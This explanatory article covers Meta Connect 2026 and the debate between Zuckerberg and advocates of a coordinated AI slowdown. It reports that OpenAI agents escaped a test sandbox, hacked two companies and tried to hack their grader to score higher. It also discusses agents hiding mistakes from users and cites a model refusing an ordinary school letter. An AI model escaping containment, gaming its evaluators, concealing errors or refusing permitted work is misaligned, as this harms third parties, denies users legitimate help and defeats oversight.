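# Meta Connect 2026: the VR glasses, the new Ray-Ban glasses, the Muse agent and the dispute over them

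## What Meta announced at Connect on 23 September 2026

Meta Connect is the annual conference of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta uses it to present new hardware and major software updates from Reality Labs, the division that builds its virtual reality (VR) devices and AI glasses. Meta's *Save the Date* post set the 2026 conference for 23 and 24 September at the company's campus in Menlo Park, California. It listed the subjects as VR, wearables, the metaverse (the shared virtual worlds after which Meta renamed itself in 2021) and AI, in that order. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a running guide on the website VR.org, pointed out that by September the event's page put AI technologies first, AI glasses next and VR last.

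Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the keynote on the evening of the 23rd. In about an hour he presented VR glasses that weigh roughly 100 grams, new Ray-Ban glasses with and without cameras, and a palm-sized gadget called the Muse Charm. The common element was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had released two weeks earlier. He called Muse the "centerpiece" of the company's hopeful view of AI, according to the Associated Press report *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026).

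### VR, AI glasses and AI agents

Virtual reality, or VR, replaces what a person sees with a computer-generated scene. The device holds a small display and a lens in front of each eye. Sensors track the head and the picture shifts to match, so a wearer who turns round sees what is behind them in the scene. Most VR devices are headsets strapped to the head, and people usually control them with a controller in each hand. The new Meta VR Glasses instead track the wearer's eyes and fingers, so the wearer can open an app by looking at it and then pinching or tapping the air. Their processor, battery and storage are in a separate pocket unit, the compute puck, connected by a cable.

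AI glasses are much simpler. The wearer sees the real world through ordinary lenses, and the frame holds microphones, small speakers near the ears and usually a camera. The wearer starts an AI assistant by pressing a button or saying a phrase, and it answers aloud. Meta advertises phone calls, music, hands-free photos and video, and live translation in 20 languages. On models with a camera, the assistant can also answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. One model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display, adds a small screen in the right lens.

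An AI agent is software, and it can run on any of these devices or on a phone. *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026) explains that a chatbot gives a response, while an agent can also act. For example, a chatbot asked about dinner on Friday will suggest restaurants, while an agent can book the table. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) gives examples of what it can do, including drafting and sending an email and finding a deal on a purchase. Muse plans the job itself and carries out the plan once the user has authorised it.

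Meta's names for its AI model, agent and assistant are easy to confuse. Muse Spark is the model, the first from the company's research group Meta Superintelligence Labs. Muse is an agent that runs on that model. The glasses use a separate assistant, Meta AI, which also runs on Muse Spark in the United States and Canada. An American who buys Ray-Ban Meta glasses therefore gets the Muse Spark model but not Muse. The buyer can ask the glasses about a restaurant, but the agent that would book it will not reach the glasses until much later.

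### From Quest headsets to Ray-Bans

Meta has been building VR for more than a decade, according to Takahashi (2026) in *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing*. Its headsets are called Quest. The Quest 3 came out in 2023 and weighs about five times as much as the new VR glasses. Meta still sells it, along with the Quest 3S.

The glasses came later. Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. When Meta introduced a line under its own name earlier in 2026, starting at $299, it said the two companies had worked together for five years and had sold "millions of units". That figure is vague and comes from the seller, but nobody seriously disputes that the glasses found buyers. *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro* (Herrera, 2026) calls them the most popular smart glasses on the market.

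Meta was already leaning towards glasses at Connect 2025. The main product was the Meta Ray-Ban Display, at $799. ETCentric's *Meta Platforms Unveils New Smart Glasses and AI Wearables* also lists a second generation of the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses at $379 and a sports model, the Oakley Meta Vanguard, at $499. Tom's Guide's *Meta Connect 2025* coverage noted that there was no new Quest. Meta argued that its glasses would get better after purchase as their AI improved. Zuckerberg's larger bet is that wearable AI will eventually replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology, and Huamani and Ortutay trace that bet back to well before this keynote.

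Mark Zuckerberg, who named his company after the metaverse, told the 2026 audience that Meta had decided to focus "a little bit less on metaverse for now" and to "build fewer VR devices and only release them when we have real breakthroughs". He added that many people had turned out to be less interested in wearing a headset.

### The products and where they stand

The table gives US prices unless it shows another currency.

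| Announcement | What it is | Price | Date given at Connect | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | VR device of about 100 grams with a separate compute puck | $1,299.99 | Spring 2027 | Still to come |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | AI glasses without a camera | From $349 | 13 October | Release date past; in Meta's store menu |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | AI glasses with a camera | From $449 | 23 September | On sale since the keynote |
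| Meta Adventurer with plug-in case | Cheaper camera glasses under Meta's own name | $249 | 23 October | Release date past |
| Meta Glasses LISA Edition and Kylie Jenner Ivory | Celebrity styles of the same line | From $399 | None separately | LISA frames in Meta's store menu |
| Muse Charm | Handheld device for talking to Muse | None at Connect; now $299 | December, before the holidays | Orders open since 1 December; launch date 3 December |
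| Meta Ray-Ban Display in Canada and the UK | Existing glasses with a screen, new markets | CA$1,149 / £749 | 23 September | Orders open since the keynote |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display in France, Italy and Germany | The same | €899 | 13 October | Release date past |
| Muse on AI glasses | Software | None given | Within the coming months | Apparently still to come |
| Hearing enhancement | Software that turns supported glasses into a hearing aid | $150, or with a Meta One subscription | Later in 2026, US only | Due by the end of the year |

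The Muse Charm has progressed fastest. At the keynote, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had built only a few early working units. Ten weeks later, on 1 December, orders opened for a launch on the 3rd, according to a MacRumors report reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Muse Charm*. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, reports that buyers had to ask their Muse agent to order the device and that the price includes a year of mobile service.

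Muse support on the glasses has been slow to arrive, and it matters more to Meta's plan than anything else in the table because Meta already sells the glasses in the millions. The timing was vague from the start. CoRRiENTE's *Metaの個人AIエージェント「Muse」、AIグラスにも対応へ* (2026), a Japanese report on the keynote, said Muse would reach the glasses within the coming months, and Heaney reported "soon" on 29 September. Levytam's *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (2026) reported that the British launch on 24 November covered iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp. Glasses were not on that list. This doesn't rule out a quiet American release, but Meta would have little reason to keep one quiet. The "coming months" are also not over yet.

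Meta probably met its October dates. Its store menu included the Ray-Ban Meta Audio at the start of December, though a menu listing is weaker evidence than a delivered pair. The company's record is stronger evidence. The VR.org guide compared every Connect promise since 2023 with what followed and found that all five products with both a price and a date had shipped on time. This small sample is a mild reason to expect the VR glasses in spring 2027, since they have a price and a season, but no reason to expect Muse on the glasses in any particular month, since it has neither.

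The Meta Ray-Ban Display, the 2025 model, is arriving abroad late because Meta paused its launch in Canada, the UK, France and Italy eight months before this Connect. Germany has now been added to the launch countries. The Gen 3 Ray-Bans cost $70 more than the previous generation's starting price, an increase Engadget noted in the title of Bell (2026), *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 hands-on: Better battery life and a price hike*. Meta's cheaper option for camera glasses is now the $249 Adventurer, the model referred to in the title of Gangwar (2026), *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*.

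Meta also promised more than 100 styles across its Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta lines by the end of the year, and sales in more countries, including Singapore, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey and the Philippines.

### What did not appear

Meta announced no new Quest headset and did not change the price of the existing models. Some of the press had hoped for a new Quest when Meta announced the dates, and Android Central ran the headline *Meta Connect 2026 confirmed for September, and we're thinking AI and Quest*. The better-informed leaks had never put the next gaming headset before 2027, so Meta broke no promise, but this was the second Connect in a row without Quest hardware, and Meta had closed three of its VR studios that year. Meta also had no new VR device for the holiday season, while Valve, the owner of the Steam games store, launched its own headset, the Steam Frame, that same month at $1,059.

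Meta announced new software for the current Ray-Ban Display but did not show a successor. The software improves navigation for cyclists and public transport users and adds video calls with a lifelike hologram of the other person.

The leaks were mostly accurate. Reporters had correctly reported the puck, the camera-free Ray-Bans, the names of their frame styles and the weight of the VR glasses. But the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2025 that the VR glasses would cost less than $1,000, and Meta priced them at about $1,300.

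### Three disputes around the event

Shortly before the keynote, rival AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced systems. Zuckerberg had already distanced Meta from those calls, arguing that each laboratory can and should make its own technology safe. He used the keynote to argue for spreading powerful AI widely, which made the product launch part of the dispute over how fast AI should advance. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told the audience that Muse brings everyone "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg's term for a very capable AI that works for one individual's goals.

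A more everyday dispute concerns the cameras. People have used camera glasses to film others without permission, and the product has picked up the ugly nickname quoted in the title of Gangwar (2026), *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*. Meta says its glasses have built-in safeguards for the people nearby. On the same evening that it launched the camera-free Ray-Ban Meta Audio, it also launched a new generation of camera Ray-Bans and cut the entry price of its camera glasses to $249. Even so, the Audio model can look like an admission that the safeguards have not persuaded everyone. Bystanders have as much stake as buyers in whether camera glasses are acceptable on a train or in a changing room, but they have no say in the purchase.

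Demand for these products is uncertain. Muse reached first place in Apple's US App Store in September, which shows curiosity, but installing an app takes much less commitment than buying hardware. Apple's Vision Pro, a headset at around $3,700, failed to catch on with consumers, which Herrera attributes partly to its size, weight and cost. Meta (2026) promises VR glasses that people can comfortably wear for hours, at about a third of Apple's price. That should help with people who were put off by weight or price, but it will do little for those who never found a reason to use a headset. Zuckerberg recommended the Charm as the fastest way to reach Muse "if you're not wearing glasses", but most people without Meta's glasses already carry a phone, where Muse is available as an app.

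## Meta's case for putting AI in everyone's hands

Zuckerberg opened the keynote by acknowledging that people in the AI industry disagree about how the future will go. At Meta, he said, "we are optimists because we believe in people". He then set out three beliefs, quoted by Huamani and Ortutay: that giving people power is the source of prosperity, that the highest purpose of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) is "creation and invention — not automation", and that the way to a safe future is to distribute the technology widely, with checks and balances, rather than leave it "in the hands of just a few". *Zuckerberg defiende «empoderar a las personas» con la IA* (Pérez, 2026) reports that he also called building an act of love.

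Zuckerberg had made the argument at length before the keynote, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, and in a post on X on 15 September that referred back to it. The essay's title was already a Meta slogan in July. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026), published on 23 July, describes a video advertisement and a Facebook post in which Zuckerberg wrote that "the future is for everyone".

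### What "personal superintelligence" means

Zuckerberg used the term a year before the essay, in a mid-2025 memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. He told staff that Meta's new AI group would work towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". In a public letter on 30 July 2025, he said the AI would help people reach their goals, make what they want to see in the world and "be a better friend". He contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry, who he said wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", with humanity living on "a dole of its output" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

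"Personal" therefore refers to who directs the AI. The 2026 essay describes how Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and comments on his training. It also plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends, and orders the ingredients. He expects everyone to have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career, finances and relationships, along with a tutor with unlimited patience and tools for starting a business.

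### The argument in outline

The keynote, the essay and the post together make one argument:

1. Prosperity comes from giving individuals the power to pursue their own aims.
2. Superintelligence does most good when people use it to invent new things, and less when companies use it to automate existing jobs.
3. Powerful AI is safer when many people and companies hold it and can check one another than when a few hold it, however well they mean.
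4. Every AI lab already has good reason to make its systems safe. Customers will reject agents that disobey them, and a lab whose models cause harm faces legal liability.

Meta argues that labs should spread superintelligence as widely and cheaply as they can, and that each should set its own safe pace rather than join a coordinated slowdown.

### Prosperity and invention

Zuckerberg relies on history for the first premise. He writes that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, and his examples are the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly, the bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, and the kid in a garage who wanted everyone to have a computer. These famous examples illustrate the claim but can't establish it. He also forecasts faster economic growth, smaller companies but more of them, and "more employment over time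 rather than less". These forecasts are easier to check because they can eventually be compared with ordinary statistics on jobs and new businesses.

Zuckerberg's historical argument rests on a value judgment that people, not a superintelligence or a group of experts, should decide what matters in their own lives. He presents this as a lesson of democracy and economics. But someone could accept all his economic forecasts and still want experts to make the final decision on some uses of AI, and employment figures would not settle that disagreement.

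The premise about invention also combines a value with a prediction. In the keynote, Zuckerberg called invention the "highest purpose" of superintelligence, which is a view about what people ought to do with it. In the essay, he predicts that invention will be its greatest contribution. He reasons that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, while there is no limit to the useful things an AI could invent for them.

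Zuckerberg then explains why this should protect jobs. However intelligent AI becomes, the processing power it runs on, called compute, will be limited, so using it for one task means not using it for another. If inventing a new drug is worth far more than automating a clerk's work, the compute should go to the drug and the clerk should keep the job. This argument holds only if inventions are in fact worth more than the savings from automation. Zuckerberg treats the outcome as open. He expects a much harder transition if the labs that concentrate on automating office work lead. If people's abilities grow as fast as automation does, they can take on new kinds of work before their old jobs change. He says "recent statistics" make the second outcome look more likely, but does not say which statistics.

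Meta applies the same reasoning to distributing compute. It promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more will pay through what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism", which is supposed to give each buyer the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people value most. An auction measures value by what people will pay, so the promise to include everyone depends mainly on how good the free version is.

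### Safety through a balance of power

In the essay's most distinctive argument, Zuckerberg rejects the idea that a lab could, given enough time, perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that because people's values conflict, any single system would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He thinks safety should come instead from people and institutions with competing interests keeping each other in check, which is how democracies limit power.

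He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when the richer side can often buy better representation. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same tool, defenders would use it to find and fix the weak points first.

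In the cybersecurity example, Zuckerberg claims that widely shared AI helps defenders more than attackers. He supports this with the security record of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and repair. He also says the AI company Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Researchers can test whether defenders benefit more by comparing how quickly attackers exploit flaws with how quickly defenders fix them as strong models spread.

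Zuckerberg is less certain about biology, where the knowledge that helps scientists design drugs could also help someone design a harmful compound. He asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that dangerous synthesis has been possible for decades and has rarely become a significant problem, but says the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. Until then, he wants governments to focus on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and on approving new treatments faster.

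The danger Zuckerberg stresses most is concentration. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. In a September podcast, he called it "quite dangerous" that some labs train more advanced models and then don't release them, as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports. On this view, a lab that withholds its best model for safety creates the risk it fears, because nobody outside has a system strong enough to check it.

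Zuckerberg does leave a considerable role for government. He proposes that labs give it intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and lend it engineers, so that officials can secure critical systems before the public release without delaying it. He argues that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let rival countries overtake, which is partly why he opposes delay. He also supports continued export controls on chips to slow those rivals.

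Zuckerberg founded and controls Meta, which is hard to reconcile with his argument for dispersing power. He writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He urges other labs to do something similar, and thinks an industry-wide version would help.

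### What happens if AI improves itself

Zuckerberg directly addresses the hardest problem for this theory, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version then makes further improvements. Sources, the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter, calls this passage the most novel part of the essay.

Zuckerberg imagines a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power. A lab with 1% of the world's compute could then produce slightly more intelligence than the other 99% combined, and it would have the single dominant superintelligence that he wants to prevent. But he also thinks that any lab that refuses to put substantial compute into self-improvement will fall behind.

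Zuckerberg's answer is to build much more compute. Meta, other labs and cloud companies would use enough of it on self-improvement to remain competitive, while committing the "significant majority" to goals that people set. A majority of the hardware would not be enough if only one lab made the hundredfold gain, so the plan also needs several labs to reach self-improvement at about the same time, or the gains to spread quickly. Zuckerberg calls simultaneous arrival the simplest way to keep a balance, but nobody can test in advance whether it will happen.

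He also writes that labs should watch a self-improving system's objectives carefully and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He is therefore more open to coordination than his September post suggests.

### Why labs would act safely on their own

In that post, Zuckerberg was responding to a proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. He named no company, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at whatever pace safe training requires. Most of his opponents would agree that labs have this responsibility, but they dispute whether the incentive is strong enough.

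Part of the incentive comes from customers, and that part depends on what Zuckerberg means by alignment. The term usually means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what humans want. Zuckerberg defines it more narrowly, as making an agent share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He objects to labs that build in their own values instead. He says one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

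He argues that a lab that neglects alignment, defined this way, will lose customers, because people won't give an agent their private details and important tasks unless they trust it, and they won't trust one that works against them. In the post he describes trust and alignment as fast becoming the capabilities that set agents apart, and concludes, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind."

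Zuckerberg writes in the essay that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, the labs will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. That follows only if users can tell when an agent is working against them. Independent evaluators could check this by comparing people's trust in their agents with the agents' actual behaviour. Zuckerberg says Meta already uses outside evaluators in several areas, and he wants the field to be larger and more diverse.

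Customer pressure may not protect people other than the customer. An agent could obey its owner perfectly while harming somebody else, and the owner would have no commercial reason to give it up. Legal liability is meant to cover that case, because the injured person can sue the lab. In August, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). The case had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that liability can be large enough to matter to a company of Meta's size. However, the company pays after the alleged harm, so liability prevents harm only when a lab expects to have to pay and acts early.

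Zuckerberg gives Muse as his example of a lab acting early. He wrote that Meta held back the agent for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". This is a single case, described by the company that made the decision, but it is the right kind of evidence for his claim, because Meta lost time in a competitive market and no agreement with rivals required the delay.

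### How the products fit the argument

Muse is the "centerpiece" because Meta intends to use it to put superintelligence in individual hands. Alexandr Wang said at the keynote that having an agent had been a "sign of someone who is completely AI-pilled", slang for a committed enthusiast. He argued that Muse makes agents accessible to everyone else. Zuckerberg was more careful about how far along Muse is. He expects it to "grow into the personal superintelligence" that billions of people will use, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain*. Meta had likewise called the Muse Spark model only a first step.

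Glasses are part of Meta's case because an agent needs to know about a person's life to help with it. At Connect 2025 Meta called glasses the only kind of device that lets an AI see what the wearer sees, hear what they hear and talk with them throughout the day. In the essay Zuckerberg adds that glasses let people use the agent while staying "present in the moment" with others. A phone also has a camera and microphone, but its owner has to take it out and point it at something.

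An agent with that much access could also be used to watch its owner, which would defeat the purpose of giving individuals more power. Zuckerberg therefore promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a person's information or hand it to anyone else. He compares it to WhatsApp's encryption. Fried reports that at the time of the keynote, Meta was still working on a version of this protection for Muse and preparing a related system, Private Processing, for the glasses.

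## The case for slowing AI down and for doubting Meta

Several rival executives disagree with Zuckerberg. They think that labs in a race won't slow down enough by themselves, and they want companies and governments to agree on limits. Other critics, many of them journalists, distrust Meta in particular because Zuckerberg also promised that social media would empower people.

### Who called for a slowdown

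The calls came after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents then hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

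By 29 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including some at Meta, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted the ability to slow the research down and were not asking for a pause. The AI education firm SmarterX lists Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, among the signatories. Zhao's signature doesn't contradict Zuckerberg, because someone can want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet, but it does mean that someone at the top of Meta's own AI group shares the worry.

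Amodei (2026) set out the most detailed plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press survey of executives' positions, shows that they did not all want the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected progress to stay rapid but thought "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk, founder of the lab xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had suggested in the summer that rivals get a week or two to test each other's new models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's direction and has proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, to test models for national security risks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief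 executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said a handful of companies must not control it. Zuckerberg has a similar worry but draws a different conclusion from it.

Politicians were also pressing the labs. On 10 August, the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their companies were losing control of their technology. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". On the day of the Connect keynote, the press reported on a bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that would ban superintelligence. Amodei does not go nearly that far, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping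 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What Amodei proposes

By "pacing", Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives a team of independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
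2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so it needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

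For the international step, Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most achievable. He thinks it would be harder to get the US and its adversaries to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

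Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the OpenAI incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and its timing can be checked by September 2027.

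He also thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, so researchers had little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

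### Why incentives might fail

Zuckerberg thinks customers and the courts already give each lab enough reason to be careful. People who want a slowdown reply that the incentive to win can be stronger. Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two labs with equally good models might both be happier if each spent six more months on safety than if neither did. But if one lab waits, the other can take its customers by releasing early, and if one releases early, the other loses customers by waiting. Releasing early is therefore better for each lab whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with the result they liked less. An agreement solves the problem if each lab can check that the other is keeping to it, which is why Amodei starts with evaluators.

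Zuckerberg accepts part of this reasoning, since he expects labs that hold back on self-improving AI to fall behind. If he is right, a cautious lab will fall further behind the faster its rivals move.

There is some evidence that commercial pressure has already outweighed caution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, they did so even though OpenAI had a reputation to protect and could expect lawsuits if something went wrong.

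Some evidence also supports Zuckerberg. Meta says it delayed Muse for months, and Anthropic invited evaluators in without any agreement. Amodei has his own theory of good incentives, the "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He and Zuckerberg agree that competition can make labs safer, but disagree about how much. Letting evaluators in means giving up some privacy and perhaps being embarrassed, but a lab that held back its best model for a year could lose the market, and no lab has yet done that alone. So far, incentives seem to work for precautions that require small sacrifices, while the case for coordination rests on those that could seriously hurt a lab's business.

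Customers are also a poor safeguard for people who aren't customers. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs during a test, when no customers were using them. Zuckerberg would answer that the victims can sue. The threat of a lawsuit works for small and medium-sized harms, but it does least to prevent the worst accidents. Damage on the scale Amodei fears could bankrupt a lab, and its owners would lose no more than that in an even larger disaster.

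A user may still be unable to tell a well-aligned agent from one that is good at looking well aligned. The OpenAI agents tried to hack the "grader", the system evaluating their performance. A person judging a personal agent is in a similar position to that grader, because they see a tidy inbox or a cheap flight but would have trouble finding out how the agent got that result or whom it harmed. An agent that learned to satisfy customers by hiding its mistakes would easily pass Zuckerberg's market test.

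The evidence comes from a test of hacking skills, so it doesn't show that any agent on sale behaves that way. It is still a good reason to want inspectors who can see more than the user does. Amodei includes his own company in this. Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out.

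### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, shares Zuckerberg's position and puts it more bluntly, saying that market forces are already enough and "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia sells the chips that every lab wants more of, so a slowdown would hurt it directly.

China is a more serious difficulty. Zuckerberg fears that even a short delay could let rival countries overtake, while Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". Who is right depends mostly on how far ahead the American labs are and whether China would slow down too. Amodei admits that Chinese cooperation will be hard to get.

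The companies calling for a slowdown also have mixed motives. ABC News noted in mid-September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year. Rebecca Bellan, a TechCrunch journalist, said in August that the labs talked about slowing down but were "not doing any of that, of course". Zuckerberg asks a fair question in his essay, which Bellan's colleague Anthony Ha picked out as its best point: if you believe AI will end badly, why are you building it? Amodei answers that abstaining would leave the technology to authoritarian states. That may be so, but the same argument supports going fast, and he has to explain why it justifies building AI but not racing to do so.

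### Why critics distrust the messenger

The press attacked Zuckerberg's essay as soon as it appeared. Russell Brandom, AI editor of the technology site TechCrunch, wrote on 10 August that it was "exactly why people don't like AI". His colleagues discussed his article on TechCrunch's Equity podcast a few days later, and *Why people aren't buying Mark Zuckerberg’s AI future* (Ha, 2026) is an edited version of the conversation.

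They agreed with Brandom that part of the trouble is who is making the promise. Bellan recalled that Zuckerberg once said he wanted everyone to have a social network and a way to talk to their friends. Instead, she said, "we have ragebaiting and advertisements, and not connection." Kirsten Korosec found the essay "Pollyannish". She accepted that AI might become a great tool for humanity but thought Zuckerberg had left out the extreme costs.

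Bellan also suspected a commercial motive. Meta is behind in the race to build the most capable models, she said, so it is trying to win at personal AI instead. A company that is behind has an interest in opposing a slowdown, which could keep it behind. She had looked into trying Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta meant people to run on their own devices, and found it would not run on her MacBook. Korosec said it was not for everyone yet.

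In *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, a hostile article on the San Francisco news site SFist, Barmann (2026) also cites the Facebook data scandal involving the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He asks whether Meta is "serving people" when it lays off staff and gives their work to AI agents.

None of this refutes Zuckerberg's theory that spreading AI widely makes the world safer, which could be true whoever proposed it. But his record matters because he also asks people to rely on Meta's judgement and give its agent access to their private lives. He claims that customers abandon products that work against them, yet billions of people stayed on Facebook despite complaints about the advertising, the angry posts and the loss of privacy. They stayed partly because their friends were there, and an agent that has learned someone's habits and holds their passwords could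 be just as hard to leave. This seems to be the critics' most damaging point, because it undermines the incentive that Zuckerberg relies on most.

Meta answers by promising to limit its own power through its independent directors and a private mode for its agent. Bellan praised Llama, the family of AI models that Meta released for others to build on, as "a great tool". A promise kept in that area counts in Meta's favor, but it tells us less about a consumer product that has to earn money from people's attention or purchases.

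### What Meta signed at the White House

On 3 December, the White House named Meta as one of six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Meta's agreement looks odd because its chief executive had said in September that ensuring safety was up to each lab.

The commitment dates from 29 September, six days after the keynote, when Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI. The other signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which the White House listed in December under SpaceX. The accord fits on one page, and President Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported. It is voluntary and sets no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes its four layers:

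- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts by models to get into other systems.
- An internal team with real authority checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they uncover.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
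- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

Zuckerberg seems to have proposed and drafted the pact as well as signed it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who says Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before, the same week as Connect. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched the idea at that dinner, held for China's president Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft.

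The accord had no dates until the December meeting. The companies have now promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

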